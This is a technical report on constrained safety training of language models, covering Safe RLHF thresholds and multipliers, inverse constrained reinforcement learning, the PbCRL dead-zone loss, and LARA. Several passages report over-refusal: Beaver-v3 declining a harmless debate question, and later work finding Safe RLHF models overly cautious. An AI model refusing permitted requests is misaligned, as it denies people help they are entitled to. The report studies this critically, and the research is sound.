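The researchers chose the thresholds and list them in a table of hyperparameters, but the paper gives no reason for any of them. A reader can't tell whether the researchers tried other values or what level of harm they had in mind.

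A copy of the training script from PKU-Alignment, the group that released Safe RLHF, sets the threshold to 0.0 and the starting λ to 1.0 without explaining either value. It averages cost over a window of 128 and caps λ at 5, though the paper's table doesn't list the cap. The cap keeps λ from growing without bound, but if the model's average cost is still above the threshold when λ reaches 5, the script stops enforcing the limit and continues training with a fixed penalty of 5.

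Liu, Wu and colleagues prove in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that capping the multiplier leaves the problem unchanged if the cap allows at least one optimal multiplier. The proof assumes the usual condition that some policy stays strictly below the threshold. A cap of 5 is therefore harmless if an optimal multiplier is 5 or less, but nobody knows before training whether this is the case.

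One possible reason for the change from 0 to −3 is that the average cost was already below 0 after the first round, in which case a threshold of 0 would no longer have required anything. Each round had a new cost model with its own scale, so the change can't be read as a tightening of exactly three units, and even the two thresholds of −3 aren't directly comparable.

### How the prompt mix changes the limit

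The same threshold can also demand more or less depending on the prompts. If a share q of the prompts comes from red-teaming, in which researchers write prompts to provoke harmful responses, the average cost is

E[c] = q · c_red + (1 − q) · c_rest

where c_red and c_rest are the average costs on red-team prompts and on all others. Suppose the model averages −5 on the others and τ = −3. With the second round's share of red-team prompts, the average cost on those prompts could be as high as +16 before the model broke the limit. With the third round's share it could reach +12. If half the prompts came from red-teaming, the model would have to average −1 or lower on them. Adding red-team prompts tightens the limit, but at 9 or 11% of the mix they have so little weight that the threshold scarcely protects against failure on them.

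The rest of the prompt mix changed more. Unsolved and red-team prompts together fell from 66% in the first round to 40% in the second and 28% in the third. A model with an average cost of +2 on these difficult prompts and −5 on the easier ones would average −0.4 overall on the first mix, −2.2 on the second and −3.0 on the third. Without any change in behaviour, it would meet the first round's limit, fail the second's and just meet the third's.

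The example somewhat overstates the effect, since part of the shift is relabelling. Dai and colleagues explain in their preprint that training had solved most of the safety prompts, so they used red-teaming to restore the balance. Still, they adjusted the mix at the start of every round, and each adjustment also changed how strict τ was. Comparing thresholds across rounds or projects therefore requires the list of prompts as well as the value of τ.

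The labelled pairs changed along with the prompts. In the first round, 44% of the pairs contained two harmful responses and 41% contained two safe ones. By the third round, those shares were 6% and 83%. In most of the comparisons that trained the last cost model, labellers therefore judged which of two safe responses was safer. These comparisons spread out the scores below zero, which offset harm in the average.

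### Results from 2023

Three rounds of Safe RLHF turned Alpaca-7B into Beaver-v3 and reduced the share of responses that annotators judged harmful on the evaluation set from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Dai and colleagues also had human judges and GPT-4 compare the models' responses in pairs, and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

| Gain from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Human judges | GPT-4 |
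|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +363.86 | +244.91 |
| Harmlessness | +237.98 | +268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point lead means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a 238-point lead means about 80%. Both kinds of judge found an improvement, though the human judges saw a bigger gain in helpfulness.

Steps other than the constraint also contributed to the results. Each round added new labels and, from the second round on, new attacks on the latest model. The team also picked a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, by combining scores from its reward and cost models with human judgments on a small test set. This was meant to catch over-optimisation, and the team did the same for the methods it compared with Safe RLHF. Human judgment, as well as the threshold, therefore affected how cautious the final model was.

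The same project assembled the evaluation set from prompts written for its 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the red-team prompts. The 2.45% figure is an average over that set, and a soft constraint can leave harm concentrated on a few kinds of prompt. In the red-team results, for example, Beaver-v1 was asked for the ideal murder weapon. It refused, discussed knives and semiautomatic guns, and then refused again. When asked to argue as someone who thinks all Muslims are dangerous, it did so at length.

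Beaver-v3 declined both requests. It also declined to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, a question Beaver-v2 had answered. Dai and colleagues present this refusal as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate might call it over-refusal. Their evaluation mostly tested safety, so it provides little evidence of how often Beaver-v3 turned down harmless requests.

### Seven fixed penalties and a plain classifier

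To test whether the changing multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues trained models on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 and above made the models more harmless but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced models, but these still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

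A second test replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safe-or-harmful classifier, which improved harmlessness much less. One plausible reason is that a classifier learns to separate safe responses from harmful ones but learns little about which of two harmful responses is worse. Its output would then provide weak guidance for making a harmful response less harmful during training.

The opposite change, training the cost model on comparisons alone, also failed. The model ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but the sign of its output matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time, far less often than when the loss included the label terms.

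### What an adaptive multiplier can add

The comparison with fixed penalties is surprising because, in theory, a fixed penalty with the right weight has the same solution as the constrained problem. A perfectly trained Safe RLHF model should therefore match one of the fixed-penalty models. If it beats all of them, the difference must come from how the models were trained.

The most obvious candidate is the grid of weights. It jumps from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 5, so the right weight may fall between the values tested. This matters if small changes in the weight have large effects, as they do in control tasks. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They found that the outcome was highly sensitive to the multiplier and that the best value differed for each task.

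The drift penalty may also have differed in strength. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ, but the published formula for fixed penalties does not divide by 1 + ν. At a weight of 2, Safe RLHF would therefore hold the model to the reference model three times as tightly as the fixed penalty does, and at a weight of 100, 101 times as tightly. If the code follows the formulas, the high fixed weights left the models much freer to exploit errors in the cost model. The test would then have compared two strengths of the drift penalty as well as two ways of setting the weight.

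A third possibility is that changing λ during training helps in itself. A λ that is high while the model is harmful and falls once it is safe acts as a training schedule, and a model trained for only a few hundred steps may learn a policy that no constant weight would have produced. That would be a real advantage, but it would come from the schedule rather than the constraint.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations by training again from the start with λ fixed at the value where it settled, while keeping the division by 1 + λ. Dai and colleagues report no such run. Spoor and colleagues made a similar comparison in control tasks. They took the best fixed multiplier for a given cost limit from their earlier results and compared it with two automatic update rules, the additive rule and a more elaborate one that also reacts to the size and recent growth of the violation. With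 ten runs per setting and two cost limits per task, which of the two update rules performed better depended on the task and the limit.

Robots that walk or steer around obstacles are very different from language models, and their costs build up over many steps instead of being assigned once per response. The finding still weakens any general claim that one way of adapting λ is superior. Spoor and colleagues also note that researchers often set the cost limit arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is. The unexplained limits of 0, −3 and −3 fit that description.

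The clearest benefit of an adaptive multiplier is that it searches for the weight on the cost during a single training run. One round of Safe RLHF training took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs, so trying seven fixed weights would take 70 to 140 hours if each run lasted as long. The search would also have to be repeated in the next round, when the reward model, the cost model and the prompts had all changed. The adaptive method avoids these repeated runs, but somebody still has to choose a threshold, a starting λ and a step size.

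### Later re-runs and the question of over-caution

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence on newer models in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They trained three open models with Safe RLHF on the PKU-SafeRLHF data as a baseline for their own method. Another baseline, Reward Soup, trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters. It is a useful contrast with Safe RLHF because it has no threshold or multiplier, though it doesn't use a fixed penalty either.

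The table gives two sets of scores, one from the reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team trained on data from all three rounds, and one from GPT-4o. In the first set, harmlessness is the cost with its sign reversed. Higher is better in every column.

| Model and method | Helpful (reward model) | Harmless (cost model) | Helpful (GPT-4o) | Harmless (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
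| Llama-3.2-3B, Reward Soup | 0.46 | 4.76 | 5.55 | 8.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 |
| Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Reward Soup | −1.81 | 2.90 | 4.90 | 8.70 |

Safe RLHF has no consistent lead. On the smaller Llama model, it does better when scored by the reward and cost models but worse when judged by GPT-4o. On the larger Llama model the differences are small, and on Mistral it does worse on every measure. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so the Mistral result may reflect poor settings. That result does suggest that an adaptive multiplier doesn't remove the need for tuning.

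Liang and colleagues say that Safe RLHF overemphasizes harmlessness and produces overly cautious models. The Mistral results fit this description. Of the five methods tested, Safe RLHF was the least helpful according to both judges and the second most harmless according to GPT-4o. The results for the larger Llama model fit it poorly, because GPT-4o rated Safe RLHF second most helpful there.

These scores are indirect evidence, because a model can be unhelpful without refusing anything. A direct measurement would count refusals on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both Llama models averaged a cost of about −5, well below either threshold used for the Beaver models. If their training used a threshold of 0 or −3, they ended up more cautious than the limit required. A slow multiplier would produce this gap by continuing to penalize harm after the model had met its limit. The gap could also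 have other causes, because the test prompts and perhaps the cost scale differed from those in training.

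## Inferring constraints from demonstrations and preferences in control tasks

Safe RLHF uses thresholds of 0, −3 and −3 but gives no reasons for them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead infers a limit from the behaviour of an expert who already respects it, such as a careful driver. Most ICRL experiments use simulated robots and vehicles with a known true cost, so researchers can check whether a learned constraint is right, which they cannot do in this way for language models.

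### Working backwards from an expert

An ICRL algorithm starts with a set of expert demonstrations, a reward function and no constraints. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward under the constraints inferred so far.
2. Compare this policy with the demonstrations, and add a constraint against something that the policy does and the expert avoids.

The loop ends when the policy reproduces the expert's behaviour. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that crosses a grid by the shortest path. In the first round the agent heads straight for the goal. The expert took a detour, so the algorithm forbids part of the direct path. The agent then finds another shortcut that the expert never used, and the algorithm forbids that one too. This repeats until the expert's route is the best one left.

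Many constraints can explain the same demonstrations. In a grid world, for example, forbidding every square the expert never visited would always explain them, but it would also rule out harmless squares that weren't on the expert's route. Most methods therefore look for the smallest constraint that explains what the expert did.

### Hard constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this search into a problem of statistical estimation. According to Liu and colleagues, their method applies to environments with a finite number of states and predictable moves. It treats the expert as someone who never takes a forbidden trajectory and who takes each permitted one with probability

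exp(reward) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding a trajectory that the expert never took removes a term from Z, which makes the demonstrations more probable. The gain is largest when the forbidden trajectory has a high reward.

Suppose three routes have rewards of 10, 9 and 5, and the expert always takes the second. With no constraint, the formula gives that route a probability of 0.27. Forbidding the first route raises this to 0.98, so the expert's decision to give up the higher reward is evidence that the first route is forbidden. Forbidding only the third route leaves the probability at 0.27. The algorithm adds one forbidden state at a time, and a penalty for each addition stops it from forbidding the third route, which would barely raise the probability.

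The formula matches the best hard-constrained policy for a language model, except that every permitted trajectory starts with equal weight instead of its weight under a reference model. The threshold is zero because Scobee and Sastry treat constraints as absolute. The demonstrations determine only what the constraint forbids.

Listing forbidden states is impractical when states and actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot's joints. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to estimate the probability φ that an action is permitted in a given state. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of −log φ over its steps, which is zero only if φ is 1 at every step. Training raises φ for what the expert did and lowers it for what the current policy does. An extra term discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary.

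The threshold is again zero, but the constraint is less strict in practice. Malik and colleagues' policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(reward − w · cost), where w is a positive weight. A trajectory therefore has zero probability only if the network outputs exactly zero for one of its steps. Otherwise the hard constraint acts as a heavy penalty, much as a large but finite multiplier does for a language model.

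Constraints are also harder to infer when actions have random effects. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, even a careful expert will occasionally enter a forbidden state. McPherson and colleagues (2021), whose method Liu and colleagues also describe, forbid an action when its probability of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. Their algorithm uses the data to help set this threshold as well as the cost.

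### Two meanings of soft

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses "soft" to mean a limit on the average, such as a rule that average energy use may not exceed 3 units.

Their method alternates between the usual two steps but keeps every policy it finds. In the second step, it looks for a cost function that maximizes the lowest average cost among these policies while keeping the expert's average cost at or below the threshold. This gradually pushes policies that differ from the expert's over the threshold. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the method ends with a policy equivalent to the expert's, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward.

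The practical version estimates the expert's average cost from recorded trajectories. It also raises the cost of a weighted mixture of past policies instead of the one with the lowest cost, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. Gaurav and colleagues found that Lagrange multipliers oscillated when used to adjust the cost function, so they instead add a penalty that applies only while the cost limit is exceeded. To keep the algorithm from raising and lowering the cost of the same behaviour at once, they reduce the weight of trajectories that resemble the expert's.

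Gaurav and colleagues fix the threshold before training and argue that this doesn't restrict which constraints the algorithm can learn. Multiplying the cost function and the threshold by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged, just as 3 kilometres is the same limit as 3,000 metres. The algorithm can therefore fit the cost function to any positive threshold. The strictness of the constraint depends on the expert, because the expert's average cost must stay within the threshold, so a reckless expert would produce a loose constraint whatever threshold the researchers chose.

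This argument doesn't apply to Safe RLHF, because the comparisons and labels set the scale and zero point of the cost before the threshold is applied.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use "soft" differently, to mean that the agent may violate a constraint when the benefit outweighs the penalty, as a driver might break the speed limit in an emergency. Their method learns each constraint's penalty from demonstrations and subtracts it from a known reward. Because the method has no threshold, it produces what this report calls a fixed penalty, although the demonstrations determine the penalty's size.

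In grid-world experiments by Glazier and colleagues, the agent loses 4 points for each horizontal or vertical step, gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 50 for violating a constraint. Any action has a 10% chance of failing and producing a random move. Without discounting, avoiding one violation is worth a detour of up to 12 extra steps (48 points), but not 13 (52 points). They report that their method performs about as well as the best earlier ones.

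This arrangement does not limit how often the agent violates a constraint. In a maze where every safe route is 13 steps longer, the agent would violate the constraint every time. Gaurav and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier paper from Glazier's group, writing that its constraints "do not correspond to the soft constraints of constrained MDPs".

### Why the reward has to be known

All four methods take the reward as given. Without it, a demonstration could have too many explanations. A driver who never overtakes may be obeying a rule or may enjoy driving slowly. Gaurav and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the reward is known, an algorithm can work out what an unconstrained expert would have done and treat the difference between that and the demonstration as evidence of a constraint.

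Some later methods relax this assumption by using several experts or tasks. Lindner and colleagues (2024) collect demonstrations from experts who pursue different rewards under a shared constraint, then treat any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe and everything else as unsafe. This removes the need to know the rewards, but Liu and colleagues warn that the method can perform poorly on new tasks because the agent can only recombine what it has seen. Kim and colleagues (2023) also use several tasks but assume that the rewards are known and that the true constraint belongs to a given class.

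Annotators' preferences can provide some of the information that would otherwise come from demonstrations. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) apply the Bradley-Terry model to groups of better and worse demonstrations, adding a weighted constraint term to a known reward. Because the reward is known, any part of the rankings it doesn't explain can count as evidence of a constraint. Safe RLHF separates reward from constraint by asking annotators about helpfulness and harm separately, whereas ICRL relies on the known reward.

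### When a constraint looks like a penalty

Even with a known reward, demonstrations from a single environment may not distinguish a soft constraint from a penalty. With the right penalty weight λ, both have the same best policy, so an expert who keeps the cost within a limit would behave identically to one who subtracts λ times the cost from the reward.

Suppose a route with reward 10 crosses a protected area and another with reward 9 avoids it. Experts choose each route with probability proportional to exp(reward − penalty), where the penalty applies only to crossings, and 10% of their trips cross the area. Either a 10% limit on crossings or a fixed penalty of 3.2 per crossing would explain this. If the safe route's reward fell to 7, crossings would rise to 45% of trips under the fixed penalty but stay at 10% under the limit, because λ, the penalty needed to enforce the limit, would rise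 from 3.2 to 5.2. Demonstrations from both environments could therefore distinguish the two explanations, while those from the first alone could not.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example for hard constraints. An expert always takes a route with reward 9 instead of a shorter one with reward 10 that passes through a certain state. Either a ban on that state or any penalty greater than 1 would explain the choice. If the algorithm learned a penalty of 1.5 and the longer route's reward later fell to 8, the agent would take the shorter route, worth 8.5 after the penalty, even though a ban would still rule it out.

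This overlap raises the question of whether ICRL needs its own algorithms. According to Liu and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues (2024) tried replacing them with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Their approach finds one corrected reward, r − λc, instead of a separate cost c and multiplier λ, and trains a policy on it. The cost and multiplier are easy to merge because they appear only as a product in the standard ICRL objective, apart from a term equal to λ times the threshold. That term vanishes when the threshold is zero.

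Liu and colleagues say that the simplification makes learning more stable but the constraint harder to reuse elsewhere. Recovering c from the corrected reward requires the right λ, and finding it is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. The simpler method therefore suits imitating an expert in one environment. Learning the constraint itself is worth the extra work if the safety rule will be applied to a new task, or to a language model with a retrained reward model.

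### How Safe RLHF compares

The table sets the four ICRL methods beside Safe RLHF.

| Method | Evidence | Reward | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Demonstrations | Known | Zero if permitted, positive if forbidden | Zero by assumption |
| Malik and colleagues | Demonstrations | Known | Zero or positive | Zero by assumption |
| Gaurav and colleagues | Demonstrations | Known | May take any value | Fixed in advance, with the cost fitted to it |
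| Glazier and colleagues | Demonstrations | Known | Zero or positive penalty | None |
| Safe RLHF | Comparisons and safety labels | Learned | Signed | Chosen by the researchers |

Safe RLHF first formulates its constraint as a hard limit on the cost of every response, as Scobee and Sastry's method does for every trajectory, and then as a soft limit on the average cost, as Gaurav and colleagues do. Like ICRL, it learns a cost from human evidence before solving a constrained problem, and returns to that evidence as the policy changes. But ICRL infers that a behaviour is costly from the expert's avoidance of it, whereas Safe RLHF has annotators judge the behaviour directly.

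Whether costs can be negative matters more than the table suggests. With the non-negative costs usual in ICRL, even a soft limit restricts how many trajectories can have high costs. If average energy use is at most 3 units and no trajectory can use less than zero, at most half of them can use 6 units or more, and at most a tenth can use 30 or more. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, which doesn't hold when costs can be negative, so Safe RLHF's limit on average cost is weaker than a soft limit on non-negative costs.

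The demonstrations also tie the ICRL limit to observed behavior. If experienced drivers keep a certain distance on average, that distance is at least achievable. The Safe RLHF threshold is not tied to behavior in this way. It can still work as a constraint, but there is less reason to think that −3 reflects anyone's idea of acceptable harm.

### Learning constraints from text

Liu and colleagues discuss language models briefly among their open questions. They describe Safe RLHF as learning a cost model from preferences and then solving a forward problem. They suggest instead inferring constraints directly from observed data, without preferences, which would connect RLHF with ICRL.

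The suggestion faces two obstacles. First, text has no known reward for measuring what a writer gave up by leaving something out. Second, almost every possible response is missing from any collection of good ones, so absence is weak evidence that a response is forbidden. In a grid, by contrast, a shortcut that many experts ignore may well be forbidden.

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) try to overcome these obstacles with negative demonstrations, which are examples of what the model should not do. Their framework learns the reward and a set of constraint functions from positive and negative examples. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so cost accumulates over a response instead of being assigned only at the end.

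One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate constraints. In the positive version, a model says that the capital of France is Paris. In the negative version, it says Berlin and calls the user an idiot. The negative response is both wrong and rude, so an algorithm can't tell from this pair alone which fault made it unacceptable. It would also need examples that are rude but correct, or wrong but polite.

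Chua and colleagues give each constraint its own threshold, H, on total discounted cost, so toxicity and privacy, for example, can have separate limits. Their published objective for training the policy subtracts each cost, weighted by an adjustable multiplier, but doesn't include H. Their description of the constrained problem doesn't explain how to choose H either. The reward and the constraints come from data, but the threshold must be supplied separately, as in Safe RLHF.

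The experiments used a text-based navigation game with danger zones that moved. The learned constraints reduced violations after the zones changed, and applying them to a small language model, a distilled version of BERT, brought violations to zero. These results make a case for further experiments, but they provide little evidence about open-ended conversation because danger zones in a game have clear boundaries and consequences.

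### Testing the Safe RLHF cost loss against a true cost

Control tasks can also test the loss that Safe RLHF uses. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots using comparisons and safety labels, then measured the true cost of the robots' behaviour. They call their own method preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL).

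A program, rather than people, labelled the robot data. It compared the true costs of two trajectories and preferred the lower one, and it labelled a trajectory safe if its cost was within the task's limit. The learned cost then had to average at most 0. Because the labels already reflect the task's limit, the algorithm that trains the policy doesn't need its value. As in Safe RLHF, each safety label applies to a single trajectory, while the constraint applies to the average over trajectories.

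A cost model learned from labels and comparisons can put every trajectory in the right order and on the right side of zero but still get the average wrong. In an invented example with ten trajectories, the true limit on average cost is 20. Seven trajectories have a cost of 10 and the others have costs of 25, 30 and 110, so the average is 23.5, which breaks the limit. A cost model might score the seven safe trajectories at −1 and the others at +1, +2 and +3. These scores rank and classify all ten correctly, but their average is −0.1, which satisfies the learned limit of zero.

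The error comes from the spacing of the scores. The last trajectory is far worse than the others, but the cost model scores it only one unit above the next worst. Li and colleagues argue that such heavy-tailed costs, where a few extreme values contribute much of the average, are common in control tasks because failures cascade. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit another. The Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, so it underestimates the average cost, and the robot takes too many risks.

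Safety labels fix the zero point of the cost scale. But if the labels contain no errors, they still don't determine how far apart two costs are, because the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow. The final spacing then depends on the network and on when training stops.

### The dead zone

PbCRL changes the label term for unsafe trajectories. The Safe RLHF loss asks for a cost above 0, and the new one asks for a cost above a positive number δ:

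−log σ(c − δ) in place of −log σ(c)

The term for safe trajectories stays the same. Li and colleagues call the interval between 0 and δ a dead zone. With δ = 1, an unsafe trajectory with a score of +1 adds 0.69 to the loss instead of 0.31, so training pushes its cost higher. In the example above, adding 1 to each unsafe score would raise the average from −0.1 to +0.2, and the policy would correctly fail.

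Li and colleagues prove that the change gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost at each step of training and conclude that the distribution has a heavier right tail. The proof does not fully support this conclusion, because it would also hold if every unsafe cost rose by the same amount, which would leave the shape of the tail unchanged. The proof also assumes that each trajectory's cost is updated separately, whereas a neural network computes all the costs with shared parameters.

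The dead zone also moves the zero point when annotators disagree about labels. In the original loss, the label terms alone place zero where half of the annotators call a response unsafe. With δ = 1, they place it where about 41% do. With human labels, choosing δ therefore partly means choosing what share of annotators must object before a response counts as harmful.

PbCRL also includes a term that rewards variation in the learned costs, to give the policy a clearer signal. It trains the cost model in two stages, first on 18,000 stored queries and then on 2,000 newly labelled ones about the policy's own behaviour. During the second stage, it also adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share.

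### Results in control tasks

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with three other methods on six simulated tasks. The first is an oracle trained with the true cost, which shows what is achievable. The second is a Bradley-Terry baseline that uses the Safe RLHF cost loss. The third is RLSF, from *Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* by Reddy Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024). As Li and colleagues describe it, RLSF uses feedback on longer segments to learn whether each step is safe, then adds up the resulting costs and compares the total with a limit assumed to be known.

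The table gives the average true cost after training. The first three tasks limit a walking or running robot's speed, and the others require a robot to avoid obstacles.

| Task | Limit | Oracle | PbCRL | RLSF | Bradley-Terry baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 3.26 | 5.58 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 3.66 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 4.05 | 5.89 |
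| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 8.20 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 20.05 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 4.26 | 50.78 |

The Bradley-Terry baseline exceeded the cost limit on five tasks, by 20 to 35% on the three with obstacles. Its learned cost did not reveal these violations. On Button, the learned cost averaged −0.51, within the learned limit of 0, while the true cost was more than 10 above the true limit. Yet the baseline's cost model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's on that task (82% compared with 80%). Cost models are usually judged by their accuracy on labelled examples, including in the Safe RLHF project, and this result shows that this measure can miss an error in the average cost.

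PbCRL stayed within the limit on all six tasks but lost some performance. On Push it earned 3.20, compared with 4.77 for the oracle and 4.09 for the baseline, though on Goal it almost matched the oracle. RLSF overestimated the cost on Goal, at about 90 when the true cost was 8, and earned less than a quarter of the oracle's return. A learned cost can therefore make a constraint far too strict as well as too loose.

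Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same limit of 20 on every task.

| Task | Oracle | PbCRL | RLSF | Bradley-Terry baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20.78 | 20.25 | 14.52 | 22.50 |
| Walker2d | 19.54 | 17.84 | 13.87 | 20.43 |
| Humanoid | 19.68 | 19.20 | 17.27 | 21.84 |
| Goal | 20.70 | 18.50 | 8.20 | 26.97 |
| Push | 19.82 | 20.66 | 14.42 | 28.21 |
| Button | 18.50 | 19.10 | 3.37 | 25.72 |

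The baseline exceeded the limit on all six tasks. That consistency is stronger evidence than any single figure, because some of the margins are small, Li and colleagues give no error bars for this run, and the oracle and PbCRL each went slightly over on two tasks. The right threshold also depends heavily on the task. A limit of 20 was too strict for Push and Button, so the oracle's return on those tasks fell to less than 40% of its earlier level.

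Further tests indicate that the dead zone accounts for much of the improvement. The true cost on Goal fell from 28.05 with δ = 0 to 18.50 with δ = 1. Without the second round of labelling it was 22.70, still above the limit, so PbCRL also needs fresh labels. Setting δ = 2 reduced the cost further to 16.49 but also reduced the return.

Judging by these figures, δ seems to be another way of setting the limit. Li and colleagues judged 1 to be the best starting value partly because it brought the learned costs closest to the true ones, a comparison that developers can't make when the true cost is unknown. The stored training data also came from an agent trained with the true cost. The later adjustment of δ needs only labels, but it matches the number of unsafe trajectories, not how bad they are.

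A simpler remedy is to keep the old loss and lower the threshold on average cost. Li and colleagues tried this on the Goal task and found that it reduced the true cost but balanced reward and safety less well than PbCRL. They add that in a real application, nobody would know how far to lower the threshold. Lowering τ from 0 to −3 in Safe RLHF would provide this kind of safety margin, whether or not its researchers intended it to offset underestimated costs.

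### How far this carries over to text

The spacing problem applies to any cost model trained on comparisons and yes-or-no labels. A Safe RLHF cost model could rank every response correctly and still give a catastrophic one only a slightly higher cost than a rude one. The average cost would then understate the harm, and the threshold would permit more harm than intended.

Cascading failures, the cause that Li and colleagues identify, apply less well to language models because they need a sequence of steps, and the usual set-up scores one complete response. Heavy tails in text would have to come from differences in severity between responses. A language model that carries out long tasks with software tools would be closer to the robots, since one bad action could lead to others.

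Disagreement among annotators also provides some of the missing information about how far apart responses are in cost. If 90% of annotators consider one response worse than another, the Bradley-Terry model places the two further apart than if only 60% do. But the level of agreement doesn't measure the severity of harm. Nearly everyone may agree that a mild insult is worse than a polite reply, so the model can assign a large gap in cost to a small difference in harm.

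Disagreement among annotators also weakens the dead zone's advantage. When Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the preference labels on Goal, PbCRL's learned cost distribution was still much closer to the true one than the baseline's (a distance of 36.8 versus 60.1). At 30%, PbCRL no longer had an advantage (82.8 versus 79.6). Annotators agreed on harmlessness 61% of the time in BeaverTails and 67% in Safe RLHF. If each annotator's errors were independent, about 27% and 21% of the labels would be wrong, which is close to the level at which PbCRL lost its lead.

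Results from a driving task cast some doubt on this explanation. The two methods' learned distributions were almost equally close to the true one, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the baseline, yet Li and colleagues report that the baseline exceeded the limit and PbCRL didn't. Something other than the distribution's overall shape must have contributed to the difference.

PbCRL was also tested on text in a small experiment that trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data with its human labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, compared each method's responses with those of the starting model. For harmlessness, it preferred PbCRL's responses 82.1% of the time and Safe RLHF's 76.5% of the time. For helpfulness, the figures were 80.7% and 79.4%. The average learned costs were nearly identical, at −3.03 and −2.97.

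The harmlessness result is encouraging, but it can't confirm that PbCRL corrected an underestimated average, because this test had no true cost. The comparison may also reflect differences in training. The model trained on reward alone won 72.5% of helpfulness comparisons, less than either constrained model. Li and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between helpfulness and harmlessness in text. But adding a constraint can't raise the best achievable value of the training objective, so the reward-only model may have been poorly tuned or stayed closer to its starting point.

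To repeat the robot experiment for text, researchers would need to measure how much more harmful one response is than another. They could do this roughly by assigning a number to each of the three severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Whether the average cost was too high would then depend on those numbers, and choosing them would require judging how many minor harms equal a severe one.

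## Computing the multiplier and choosing the threshold

A limit on average cost affects a language model only after it is converted into a multiplier, λ. Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training. In Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), Chittepu and colleagues instead compute it in advance, without changing the language model's parameters. Their search takes minutes, so choosing the threshold is harder than finding λ.

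### Reducing the problem to one number

LARA works at inference time. Its best results come from best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

The constrained problem asks for the best policy out of all possible ones. But the closed-form solution already gives the best policy for any λ, so λ is the only unknown left. Putting that policy into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

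g(λ) = β · E[log E_ref[exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)]] + λτ

The inner average runs over the reference model's responses to one prompt, and the outer one runs over prompts. The right λ minimises g, and the slope of g is

g′(λ) = τ − (expected cost under π_λ)

The slope is zero where the expected cost equals the threshold. If the slope is already positive at λ = 0, the expected cost is below the threshold without any penalty, and λ stays at 0.

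The expected cost never rises as λ increases, because a higher λ shifts probability from high-cost responses to low-cost ones. If one λ meets the cost limit, every larger λ does too. Binary search can therefore find the smallest λ that meets the limit by repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer.

The three-response example from earlier in the report, with τ = −3 and a search between 0 and 2, goes like this:

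| Interval for λ | λ tried | Expected cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | −3.64 | Go lower |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | −2.48 | Go higher |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | −3.28 | Go lower |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | −2.97 | Go higher |

The answer lies between 0.625 and 0.75, and ten more steps would narrow it to about 0.0001.

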